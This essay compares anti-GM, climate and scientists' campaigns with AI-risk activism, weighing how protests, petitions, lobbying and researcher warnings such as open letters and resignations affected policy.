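Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got into the news by dressing as superheroes to occupy the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, or by undressing at the World Food Summit. News outlets around the world also covered a small protest held when OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke in London in May 2023. Harrison concludes that AI protests don't have to be large to work.

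He is right that the demonstrations were small, but the wider campaign was not. It had the Austrian petition, Greenpeace's paid staff in many countries, and allies among farmers and consumer groups. A few people in costume could attract a photographer because larger organisations were ready to use the attention. PauseAI has far less support of this kind.

Some activists also destroyed crops. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and Harrison attributes part of the fall to this destruction. But companies also had little reason to test crops that no government would approve. He advises AI campaigners against sabotaging chip supplies because he expects they would lose support without changing what companies do.

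Harrison thought AI campaigners' biggest obstacle was their lack of political allies. Green parties and other sympathisers sat in several European governments in the late 1990s, but in 2023 he knew of no party in power that wanted an AI pause. AI campaigners now have some allies, including Senator Sanders and more than 70 British parliamentarians, but still no government. He also noted that AI had not yet had a trigger event like mad cow disease. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 might have been one, but most people in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of it. His comparison of lobbying budgets is out of date. He also recommended artists as allies, but PauseAI gained no obvious recruits when it approached them.

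A more basic difference is that a regional victory achieves more against GM food than it would against advanced AI. A country that bans GM food keeps most of it out of its own fields and shops, whatever farmers do elsewhere. The world's GM crop area more than quadrupled between 1999 and 2016, yet European campaigners could still reasonably say they had won. If Europe alone gave up advanced AI, Europeans would face nearly the same risk of extinction as before. Harrison recognised that a lasting pause might need an international agreement, but studied a temporary American pause because the United States controls so much of the supply of advanced chips.

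### Success without scientific support

Scientific reviews have not supported the health warnings that helped the campaign win. In 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, judged that Pusztai's experiments feeding GM potatoes to rats were too flawed to show harm. For a 2016 report, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed hundreds of studies and compared trends in cancer and other diseases in North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. The committee found no sound evidence that GM food was less safe than other food.

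So a campaign can persuade the public, the shops and several governments that a danger is real when it probably isn't. If AI campaigners cite the GM case as proof that protest works, their opponents will probably cite it as proof that protesters can be wrong. We can't tell from the GM case whether the danger from AI is real. Many AI researchers share the campaigners' fear, whereas most plant scientists thought GM food was safe, but this difference in expert opinion has nothing to do with how well either campaign was run.

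False alarms do harm. Bernauer estimated in 2003 that American exporters were losing several hundred million dollars a year, and thought Europeans were probably losing more overall. He was more worried about poor countries. European governments were reluctant to fund GM research for them, and many of those countries refused the technology for fear of losing European customers. In 2002 some governments in southern Africa objected to American food aid because it contained GM grain. Europe's science academies have also warned that EU policy affects Africa in particular, according to *Governance of Innovative Technologies*, a 2014 presentation. The size of this harm is very uncertain because nobody knows how much more food African farmers would have grown with better seed.

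The same presentation describes the EU system as a failure of evidence-based regulation, dominated by pressure groups in an anti-democratic way. Seifert, by contrast, thinks public anger made the Commission, a remote institution, answer to voters after it had approved a GM maize with little support from national governments. Both descriptions can be accurate, since voters acting on a mistaken belief can still hold officials to account.

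Campaigners also objected to GM crops for reasons that safety studies don't address. They opposed companies patenting living things, farmers having to buy seed every year, and GM pollen reaching organic fields. Some thought it wrong to move genes between species at all. Shoppers can also want to know how their food was made without having to prove that it is harmful. But health fears accounted for much of the campaign's success in 1999, and an argument about seed patents probably wouldn't have persuaded shops to remove GM food within a month.

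### The 2026 rules

On 17 June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some newer kinds of genetically altered plants. The European Commission says the change covers plants made by altering a plant's own genes at chosen points, or by adding genes from plants it could breed with. The new rules will apply from July 2028, and crops with genes from unrelated species will stay under the older law.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will escape most GM rules, but their seed bags will carry a label so that farmers know what they are planting. Plants with larger changes still need a safety assessment, and individual countries may ban farmers from growing them. The stricter category also includes any plant that tolerates weedkiller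 or produces a known insecticide, which were the traits of the soya and maize that started the controversy in 1996.

Opponents quoted in EUbusiness's *New GMOs* (2026) said the vote had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Slovakia has challenged the law in the EU's highest court, and a German organic plant-breeding association has sued separately (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Plant breeders, food processors and traders are also backing legal action, partly because they fear for their GM-free businesses (GMWatch, *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*). Many of those businesses grew up under the restrictions campaigners won in the 1990s and now have a commercial reason to defend them.

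## Why did climate activism take so long to become a mass movement?

Opponents of GM crops could ask shoppers to refuse a product. Climate campaigners had a harder task, because almost everything people did released some carbon dioxide and the worst effects lay decades ahead. In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told Congress he was 99 percent certain that the warming was a real trend. Millions of people first joined a climate protest in 2019, 31 years later.

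### Scientists, lobbyists and summits

Hansen testified during a summer of drought, heatwaves and fires in Yellowstone. Environmental groups took more interest afterwards. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* describes climate policy at the time as still bipartisan, with the Reagan administration open to acting. Governments set up a UN panel of climate scientists that year and agreed a climate treaty in 1992, both without much public pressure.

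About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, when pollution was easy to see and smell, and Congress soon passed strict laws on air and water. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) explains that the big environmental groups then hired scientists, lawyers and lobbyists to defend and extend those laws. This worked well while politicians in both parties would listen, so the groups had little reason to organise people locally.

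From 1995 the treaty also gave campaigners a yearly summit to attend. De Moor, De Vydt and colleagues (2020), in *New kids on the block*, describe modest involvement until the 2000 summit in The Hague and a peak at Copenhagen in December 2009, when up to 100,000 people demonstrated. Campaigners had presented Copenhagen as a now-or-never chance, which made it difficult to ask people back after governments failed to agree a strong treaty. Activism shrank, especially in Europe.

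### The cap-and-trade bill

In the same year the US Congress considered a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total carbon emissions and let companies trade permits within the limit. Its main backer was the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), in which heads of corporations and large environmental groups had negotiated the details for two years. They had reason to be confident, since both presidential candidates in 2008 had supported the idea. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber and Bosso, 2020) also lists 36 states with climate plans finished or under way, and 522 cities whose mayors had promised to meet the standards of the Kyoto treaty. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate's leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote.

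Skocpol compares this failure with the health insurance reform that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built a network of unions and community groups, Health Care for America Now, which kept pressing hesitant Democrats in their own districts. Climate reformers probably had more money, but they spent it mainly on expertise, bargaining and advertising. One campaign sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertisements promising "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". It started only after the House vote and didn't explain what the bill would do for families. Opponents said the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In May 2009 only 24 percent of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

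Skocpol also thinks the environmental groups were in a weak bargaining position. A company could help write the bill inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no alternative to a deal, so they kept making concessions.

An economist replying in Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cited his own research, which found that people searched online for "global warming" less in states where unemployment was rising, and that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts didn't vote for carbon controls. Skocpol's answer on unemployment is that health reform passed during the same recession. The evidence about districts is more of a problem for her comparison between the climate bill and health reform. Forty-four House Democrats opposed the climate bill, and it passed the House only because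 eight Republicans supported it, whereas health reform first passed the Senate with no Republican votes. A network that was good at pressing Democrats would have been less useful for a bill that also needed Republicans. When Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the Senate had already passed a health bill that the House could adopt, but no climate bill.

The climate campaigner Bill McKibben objected in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that passing a bill was at best half of what was needed. A partial health reform still helps some patients, but he thought a small carbon price would no longer do enough about warming. If he was right, campaigners needed even more public support than Skocpol supposed, since a tougher bill would have had more opponents. Organised supporters would probably have helped in 2010, but one comparison with health reform can't show that they would have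 saved the bill.

### Did protest divide the parties?

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. Skocpol averaged the scores for each party.

| Year | Gap between Democrats and Republicans (points) | Climate protest at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 | Almost none |
| 1980 | 13.5 | Almost none |
| 1990 | 29 | Little |
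| 2000 | 63.5 | Growing involvement in UN summits |
| 2010 | 73.5 | Up to 100,000 people in Copenhagen |

The gap widened mostly in the 1990s, before the largest climate protests, so mass protest can't have started it. Conservatives were organising against environmental policy in the same decade. Skocpol cites a study of 141 books that disputed environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005. Conservative think tanks had links to 130 of them, and the number of such books rose sharply in the 1990s. But the parties were moving apart on many other subjects too. The League also chose which votes to count, and it included more votes on climate from the 1990s on, which could have widened the gap even if no politician had changed position.

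Voters divided later and less sharply than politicians. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 percent in March 2004 to 41 percent in March 2007, and Republicans became more worried too. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a new report from the UN climate panel had attracted wide coverage. In February 2007 Fox News began regularly presenting climate science as a hoax, and doubt among Republicans grew well before the financial crisis or Barack Obama's election.

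The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, whose work Skocpol uses, found that politicians' statements and votes had the largest effect on public concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Severe weather and science news had no significant effect. The cause of the partisan division is still uncertain, because Gore was a Democratic former vice president, and his film may have both raised concern and persuaded some Republicans that climate change was a Democratic issue.

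Jaffe (2018) dates the end of agreement between the parties to after 2008, when leading politicians in both still accepted what the research implied. Skocpol dates it much earlier because she looks at how members voted. A party's leaders can accept the science while most of its members vote against acting on it.

In Britain the parties were competing to look green. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign called for one specific law, and De Moor and colleagues credit it with leading to the Climate Change Act. The House of Commons passed the Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, ten years before the school strikes. So where parties agreed, campaigners could win a major law without a mass movement.

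### Pipelines, divestment and coal

After the American bill failed, many campaigners turned from general limits on emissions to particular projects and companies. In August 2011 McKibben started protests outside the White House against Keystone XL, a pipeline that would bring oil from Canada's tar sands to the United States. Police arrested more than 1,000 people, according to Duck of Minerva. Some landowners along the pipeline's route objected to it. Because it would cross a border, the president alone could reject it.

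McKibben also promoted divestment, in which campaigners ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Students who can't do much about the global temperature can lobby their university's investment committee. In Germany, the group Ende Gelände repeatedly occupied coal mines.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019), analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015. They found that as the divestment campaign spread, once marginal ideas such as a carbon tax were discussed more seriously.

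The effect on emissions is much harder to establish. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits citizen activism with a substantial part of the progress that governments and companies have made on climate change, but the size of that part is very difficult to measure. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper et al., 2020) mapped 649 conflicts over energy projects. Developers or governments had cancelled, suspended or delayed more than a quarter of these projects. Some would have failed anyway, and cancelling a project reduces emissions only if the same fuel doesn't come from somewhere else.

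Estimates for Keystone XL differ for this reason. President Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, President Trump approved it, and President Biden revoked the permit in 2021, after which the company abandoned the project. The US State Department had concluded in 2014 that the pipeline would hardly affect how much oil Canada produced, because trains could carry the oil instead. That year Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated in *Nature Climate Change* that the pipeline could add up to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little under 2 percent of American emissions, if all the oil it carried was extra production. Stopping the pipeline may therefore have prevented a fair amount of emissions or almost none.

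Americans burned far less coal in the 2010s, while the Sierra Club was campaigning to close coal plants one by one. In *Can Coal Make a Comeback?* (2017), Trevor Houser, Jason Bordoff and Peter Marsters attribute 49 percent of the fall to cheap natural gas, 26 percent to lower demand than expected and 18 percent to renewable energy. Campaigners probably hastened some closures and helped renewable energy to grow, but cheap gas would have closed many of the plants anyway.

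### McAdam's explanation

In 2017 McAdam, who had studied the Mississippi volunteers, asked why Americans who told pollsters that climate change was a major problem had built no effective grassroots movement. He looked for the conditions that most scholars think help a movement emerge.

The first was political opportunity. Americans became aware of climate change at an especially bad time, as Congress was becoming gridlocked. Openings such as the one in 2009 didn't last.

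Organisation was also weak, even though the country had more than 400 formal climate groups. They mostly stuck to lobbying and public education and avoided disruptive protest. In a 2017 Stanford News interview, *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism*, McAdam said these groups had "virtually no impact" on federal environmental policy.

Climate change was a hard issue to frame. McAdam thinks people join a movement when they feel threatened and hope that joining will make a difference. Many Americans thought climate change was a problem for the distant future, and political gridlock gave them little reason for hope. No group "owned" the issue the way black Americans own the issue of police violence, so there was no shared identity to build on. Oil companies also paid to spread doubt, which left people feeling both less threatened and less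 hopeful, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sociology professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots climate change* (2017).

McAdam overstates some of this. Brulle estimated that environmentalists had spent considerably more than groups denying climate change, though McAdam says the deniers were much better funded. Brulle thought the deniers got more for their money because they spent it on politics and culture, while environmentalists spent theirs on developing solutions. There was also more protest than McAdam's question suggests. More than 300,000 people joined the People's Climate March in New York in September 2014, by the organisers' estimate, though a single march isn't a sustained movement.

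More importantly, gridlock in Congress can explain only the American delay. Parties in most of western Europe were much less divided over climate change, yet Europeans didn't protest in their millions before 2019 either. The distance of the danger and the lack of an owner are better explanations because they applied on both continents.

### The school strikes as a test

In August 2018, the year after McAdam's article appeared, Greta Thunberg began her strike outside the Swedish parliament. Between 1 million and 1.6 million people joined the global strike of 15 March 2019, depending on the estimate, and between 6 million and 7.6 million took part in a week of strikes that September.

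In *Protest for a future*, Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues surveyed the March strikers in 13 European cities and received 1,905 replies. Their results suggest that the biggest change was in who saw the issue as their own. School pupils now claimed it as future victims, and 74 percent of them said they were defending their own interests, compared with 60 percent of adults.

Schools, rather than environmental groups, also gave the strikers a new organisational base. They brought together people who already knew each other, as churches had in Montgomery. Only about 10 percent of the pupils belonged or gave money to an environmental group, compared with 35 percent of adults. Pupils who received a personal invitation usually got it from a friend, and fewer than 3 percent of all pupils came alone. About 38 percent of the pupils had never demonstrated before, whereas first-timers usually make up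 about 10 percent of a protest.

Hope of success had not obviously grown. Only about one striker in ten thought governments could be relied on to solve environmental problems, and about half doubted that the demonstration would make politicians keep their promises. *Protest for a future II* (de Moor, Uba and colleagues), a survey of the September strikes, found that confidence in climate policy had fallen in most of the cities that had also been surveyed earlier. Yet only about a third of the strikers felt hopeless. People may need less confidence in winning than McAdam thought, as long as they haven't given up.

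It is harder to say whether the danger had come to seem more immediate. Sweden had an exceptionally hot summer in 2018, and in October the UN panel reported how far emissions would have to fall by 2030, when a 15-year-old striker would be 27. Both may have helped, but in the American data from the 2000s, weather and science news had little effect on public concern. The political setting had not clearly improved either. McAdam had suggested that Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement might provoke a movement. The decision angered many Americans, but the strikes began in Sweden.

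The surveys are a limited test of McAdam's argument. They include only people who turned up, so they can't show why others stayed at home. McAdam was also writing about the United States, where the September survey covered only the New York march and received 97 replies from a crowd of about 250,000.

His conditions don't explain the timing very well, because schools were full of young people in 1988 too. Pupils in several countries even went on strike on the first day of the Paris climate summit in 2015, but no mass movement followed. That strike was tied to a two-week summit. Thunberg's first strike also had an end date, the Swedish election of 9 September 2018, but the Friday strikes that followed had none, and anyone who read about them could start one the next week. About 45 percent of the pupils surveyed in March said she had influenced their decision to join. Luck may also explain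 some of the delay.

The strikes also suggest that a movement may not need a concrete target to grow. Pupils who asked politicians to "listen to the science" drew millions of people, compared with the thousands who joined activists in occupying German coal mines. The pupils' demand was vague enough that almost anyone worried about the climate could agree with it. De Moor and colleagues thought the strikers might need a clearer programme to keep people involved and influence policy, but the pandemic stopped the street protests in early 2020, before the strikers had settled on one.

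## What have scientists achieved by campaigning?

Pupils who told politicians to "listen to the science" relied on the authority of scientists. Since 1945 scientists have also campaigned themselves, by lobbying, talking privately to colleagues in rival countries, challenging officials at technical hearings and helping to start mass movements. They have won several important policy changes, though usually on a narrower question than the one that worried them most.

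### The atomic scientists' lobby

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, petitioned President Truman not to use the bombs on Japan without first publishing surrender terms. The petition had no effect, but many of them were much more successful that autumn, when they campaigned publicly about who should control atomic energy in peacetime.

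On 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed military officers to run a new atomic energy commission. Scientists who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The House committee held a single day of hearings, mostly for witnesses close to the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Szilard and his colleagues went to Washington, lobbied members of Congress and set up a federation with a small office and one secretary. They won a second day of hearings, and the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation took their side. Truman dropped the bill, and the Act he signed in August 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge.

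Scientists disagreed about the May-Johnson bill, and three of the most famous, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, found it acceptable. But the scientists who opposed it had an advantage over legislators, who had to learn the physics from scratch. A Senate committee spent most of November and December studying physics, with Edward Condon, an opponent of the bill, as its adviser. Company managers have a similar advantage in what Culpepper calls quiet politics, where the public pays little attention, but the atomic scientists had it while the public was paying attention.

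The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* describes the group, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, as instrumental in passing the Act. That is probably fair, though Senator Arthur Vandenberg had also delayed the earlier bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The victory was only partial. The president could still hand weapons to the armed forces, and the Act's secrecy rules were so strict that the United States stopped sharing nuclear information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Many of the scientists had mainly wanted international control of atomic energy, and the Cold War soon ended any chance of that.

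### Fallout, baby teeth and the test ban

In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. If fallout gave each person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, to use an invented figure, anyone could reasonably ignore the risk. But it would mean 30,000 deaths among the world's three billion people, and doctors couldn't tell which cancer deaths the fallout had caused. Edward Teller, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, emphasised the risk to each individual, which he compared to that of being an ounce overweight. The chemist Linus Pauling emphasised the total number of deaths, and collected more than 11,000 scientists' signatures for a ban on testing. EBSCO, a reference publisher, credits the petition with contributing to the treaty that followed.

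In St Louis, a group of scientists and other residents found a way to show people their own exposure to fallout from nuclear tests. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, behaves in the body much like calcium. It fell with the rain onto pasture, passed through cows into milk and ended up in children's growing teeth. From 1958 the group asked parents to send in baby teeth for measurement, which gave even parents who had never met a victim of fallout a reason to think about it whenever a child lost a tooth. The group eventually collected about 300,000 teeth.

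UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, and that findings from a survey of baby teeth led to the 1963 test ban treaty. That 50-fold difference can't have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 hadn't lost any baby teeth yet. The results available before the treaty covered children born in the early 1950s and showed a much smaller rise.

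PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that earlier results did go to President Kennedy's science adviser, and that Kennedy was already seeking a ban. Mothers were campaigning in large numbers by then. In November 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought out about 50,000 women in dozens of cities. When Kennedy announced the treaty in July 1963, he admitted that the number of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" might look statistically small, but said that this was not a statistical issue.

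Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had other reasons to sign the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and they wanted to keep the bomb from spreading to more countries. But the treaty's terms closely fit the campaign about fallout. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and allowed them underground, where little fallout escapes. Negotiators had given up on a complete ban partly because they couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests.

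The treaty therefore reduced the harm that had frightened parents, but the arms race went on. The United States ran more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years, and the St Louis activists turned to other kinds of pollution, as Missouri Encyclopedia recounts. If AI campaigners lead with jobs or children's safety, those problems could likewise be addressed and their supporters move on while other risks from AI remain.

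### Pugwash and the Soviet leadership

From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately at the Pugwash conferences. They came as individuals, so they could discuss ideas that neither government had endorsed. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that contacts like these influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence.

In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. By December the idea had reached the head of a closed government, and Khrushchev had offered to accept three stations on Soviet territory. But the Americans also wanted more inspections than he would allow, so the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests.

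American scientists had to persuade their Soviet colleagues that defending a city against missiles could be dangerous. If a country has 100 missiles and its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country can restore its threat by building 100 more. American scientists made this argument at a Pugwash conference in 1964. In 1967 the Soviet premier was still telling President Johnson that missile defences saved lives, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited these defences.

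Sceptics think the scientists' influence was negligible. The Soviet state chose which of its scientists could attend, and it could use them for propaganda. Both governments also had good reason to limit missile defences, which were expensive and easy to overwhelm. In 1972 the head of the Soviet Pugwash group credited its proposals with a part in six arms agreements, but he was not a neutral judge. A reviewer in Physics Today found Evangelista's argument powerful but expected others to call it revisionist. Evangelista said in an interview that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). His evidence shows more clearly that an idea passed from scientists to officials than that officials would have acted differently without it.

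Pugwash also depended on the Soviet political system, in which a few senior scientists could reach leaders who could change policy without persuading a parliament. A similar channel for AI would need Chinese researchers whom China's leaders trust.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists

Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1969. According to the UCS's *History*, they were angry at the government's misuse of science and called for research to move from weapons to environmental and social problems. That year they criticised President Nixon's missile defence plan, which the Senate came within one vote of blocking.

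Their best-known campaign was about what happens when a pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor. Even after the chain reaction stops, the fuel stays hot enough to melt unless an emergency system quickly floods it with water. Nobody had tested such a system on a full-size reactor, and it had failed in small experiments. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Henry Kendall*, Kendall, one of the founders, says they usually wrote a technical study, held a press conference and then testified, asking for an invitation if none came. By early 1972 only he and Daniel Ford were really running the organisation. They spent about two years on government hearings about emergency cooling.

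The two could question officials at the hearings, which revealed that some of the government's own engineers had doubts. The regulator lowered the permitted fuel temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, a modest change that closed no reactors. But the hearings damaged the regulator's reputation, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency that didn't also promote nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Organized a Groundbreaking Mobilization of Scientists* credits the hearings with sparking widespread concern about reactors. Two people could achieve this because the law gave them a hearing at which officials had to answer their questions.

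### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither country would have to stop alone, and people could support the proposal without understanding the differences between missiles. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how it won over churches, unions, professional bodies and most of the public. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it.

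So a campaign about a catastrophe that hasn't happened can become enormous. But the campaign against nuclear weapons had advantages that AI campaigners lack. The missiles already existed, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and members of President Reagan's administration had talked about surviving a nuclear war.

The nuclear freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of it in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and Reagan won 49 states in the 1984 election. He had also offered voters another answer to their fear of nuclear war, a shield in space to stop incoming missiles. AI companies can similarly respond to campaigners by promising technical safeguards instead of a halt.

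The movement affected how Reagan talked and negotiated. He fought the freeze and blamed "Soviet agents" for it, but in April 1982 he also began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and arms talks opened that summer. Writing in Boston Review, Wittner quotes the conservative organiser Terry Dolan's complaint that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Wittner thinks Dolan exaggerated, but Dolan had no reason to flatter the movement. In *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by the historian Henry Richard Maar, the reviewer agrees that the movement had a significant effect on policy, as he had already argued himself.

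The movement probably deserves less credit for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. By then it had shrunk, and the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal. The changes of 1982 are better evidence of the movement's influence because they came three years before Gorbachev took office.

### Does campaigning cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they fear people will stop trusting their research. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this fear on more than 1,200 American adults. Each read about an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and saw one of six Facebook posts by him. A co-author writes in The Conversation that Wilson kept his credibility when he called for action on climate change, and even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants. He lost some credibility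 only when he argued for building more nuclear plants.

The 2017 study suggests that people object more to the policy a scientist supports than to the advocacy itself. But only about 200 people saw each post, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust. A Facebook post is also a mild form of campaigning, and the experiment didn't cover op-eds, rallies or civil disobedience, as Eos points out. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) quotes another scientist, Simon Donner, who warned colleagues not to treat the result as permission to say anything they liked.

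*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,856 Americans read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and in others no scientist appeared. The scientist's involvement didn't reduce trust in environmental scientists generally, but it also didn't increase opposition to drilling, sympathy for the protesters or donations to climate groups. The scientist took a side in every version that mentioned him, so the experiment can't show what a scientist loses by doing so.

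In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) compared activist scientists with scientists who weren't activists. In their first experiment, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures. In the second, police had arrested the activist for blocking a train, and the other scientist only taught and did research.

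| Average rating | Rallies: activist | Rallies: other scientist | Arrest: activist | Arrest: other scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence or expertise (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.65 | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.95 | 2.77 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Agreement with the message (1–7) | 5.35 | 5.43 | – | – |
| Trust in the scientist's findings (0–10) | – | – | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | – | – | 5.13 | 5.52 |

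Going to rallies lowered the scientist's competence rating by a fifth of a point and had no clear effect on whether people agreed with the message. The arrest did much more harm, but that comparison is less fair. The other scientist was described as answering everyone's questions openly with evidence, which may explain part of the gap. Every participant also rated both scientists, which makes any contrast easier to notice.

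The average can also hide a political split. After the 2017 March for Science in the United States, liberals thought better of scientists than before and conservatives thought worse of them, according to a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite. All these studies concern American opinion, and nearly all concern climate or environmental scientists, so they are only a rough guide to how the public would respond to AI researchers who campaigned.

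Opponents have other ways to weaken an expert. They can find another expert who disagrees, as Teller did with Pauling, and people who know no physics then have to choose between them. They can also look for mistakes. In 1984 the UCS estimated that Reagan's proposed missile shield would need 2,400 laser satellites, then had to cut the figure to a few hundred after critics checked the calculation. Pauling damaged his own reputation by spending years outside his field promoting vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which clinical trials failed to support.

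People also ask what an expert stands to gain. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 percent of American adults thought that concern for the public interest influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Unlike most climate scientists, who don't own shares in an oil company, many of the AI researchers who warn about AI own shares in the company building it.

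### Warnings from the people who build AI

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and others signed an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no company did. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and leading academics signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no particular policy. The president of the European Commission quoted it in a major speech that September, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The statement probably helped to put extinction on the political agenda, though the success of ChatGPT had already forced governments to discuss AI.

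In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety organised a call for international limits on AI, which it wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. In the discussion under *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers explain that they dropped the word "extinction" because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They report 300 mentions in the media, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council.

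A month later, another group asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders as well as AI scientists, according to Nolan (2025) in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. The signatures of Prince Harry and Steve Bannon can show that concern crosses political lines, but they are not evidence that the danger is real.

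All 1,134 people who signed the warning "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day in July 2026 worked at companies building frontier AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. They didn't promise to slow down themselves, unlike the biologists who agreed at the Asilomar conference in 1975 to restrict their own experiments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that progress may need to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

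The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that early signatories made up 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are rough. Anthropic's employees may have been more worried than the others, or they may have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had signed.

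Leaving a job is a more convincing sign of sincerity. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. One of his posts had 24.1 million views within two days, and others working at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI followed with their own warnings (Zeteo (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse?*). Staff can't always speak so freely. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them (South China Morning Post (2024), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower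 protections*).

Like AI executives, the atomic scientists had built the technology they warned about, and newspapers listened to them for that reason. But the atomic scientists had no company to enrich, and they were asking for limits on work that many of them had finished. AI executives are still building AI, and their warnings did little to convince the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Nobody has measured whether Coxon's 24 million views changed any minds.

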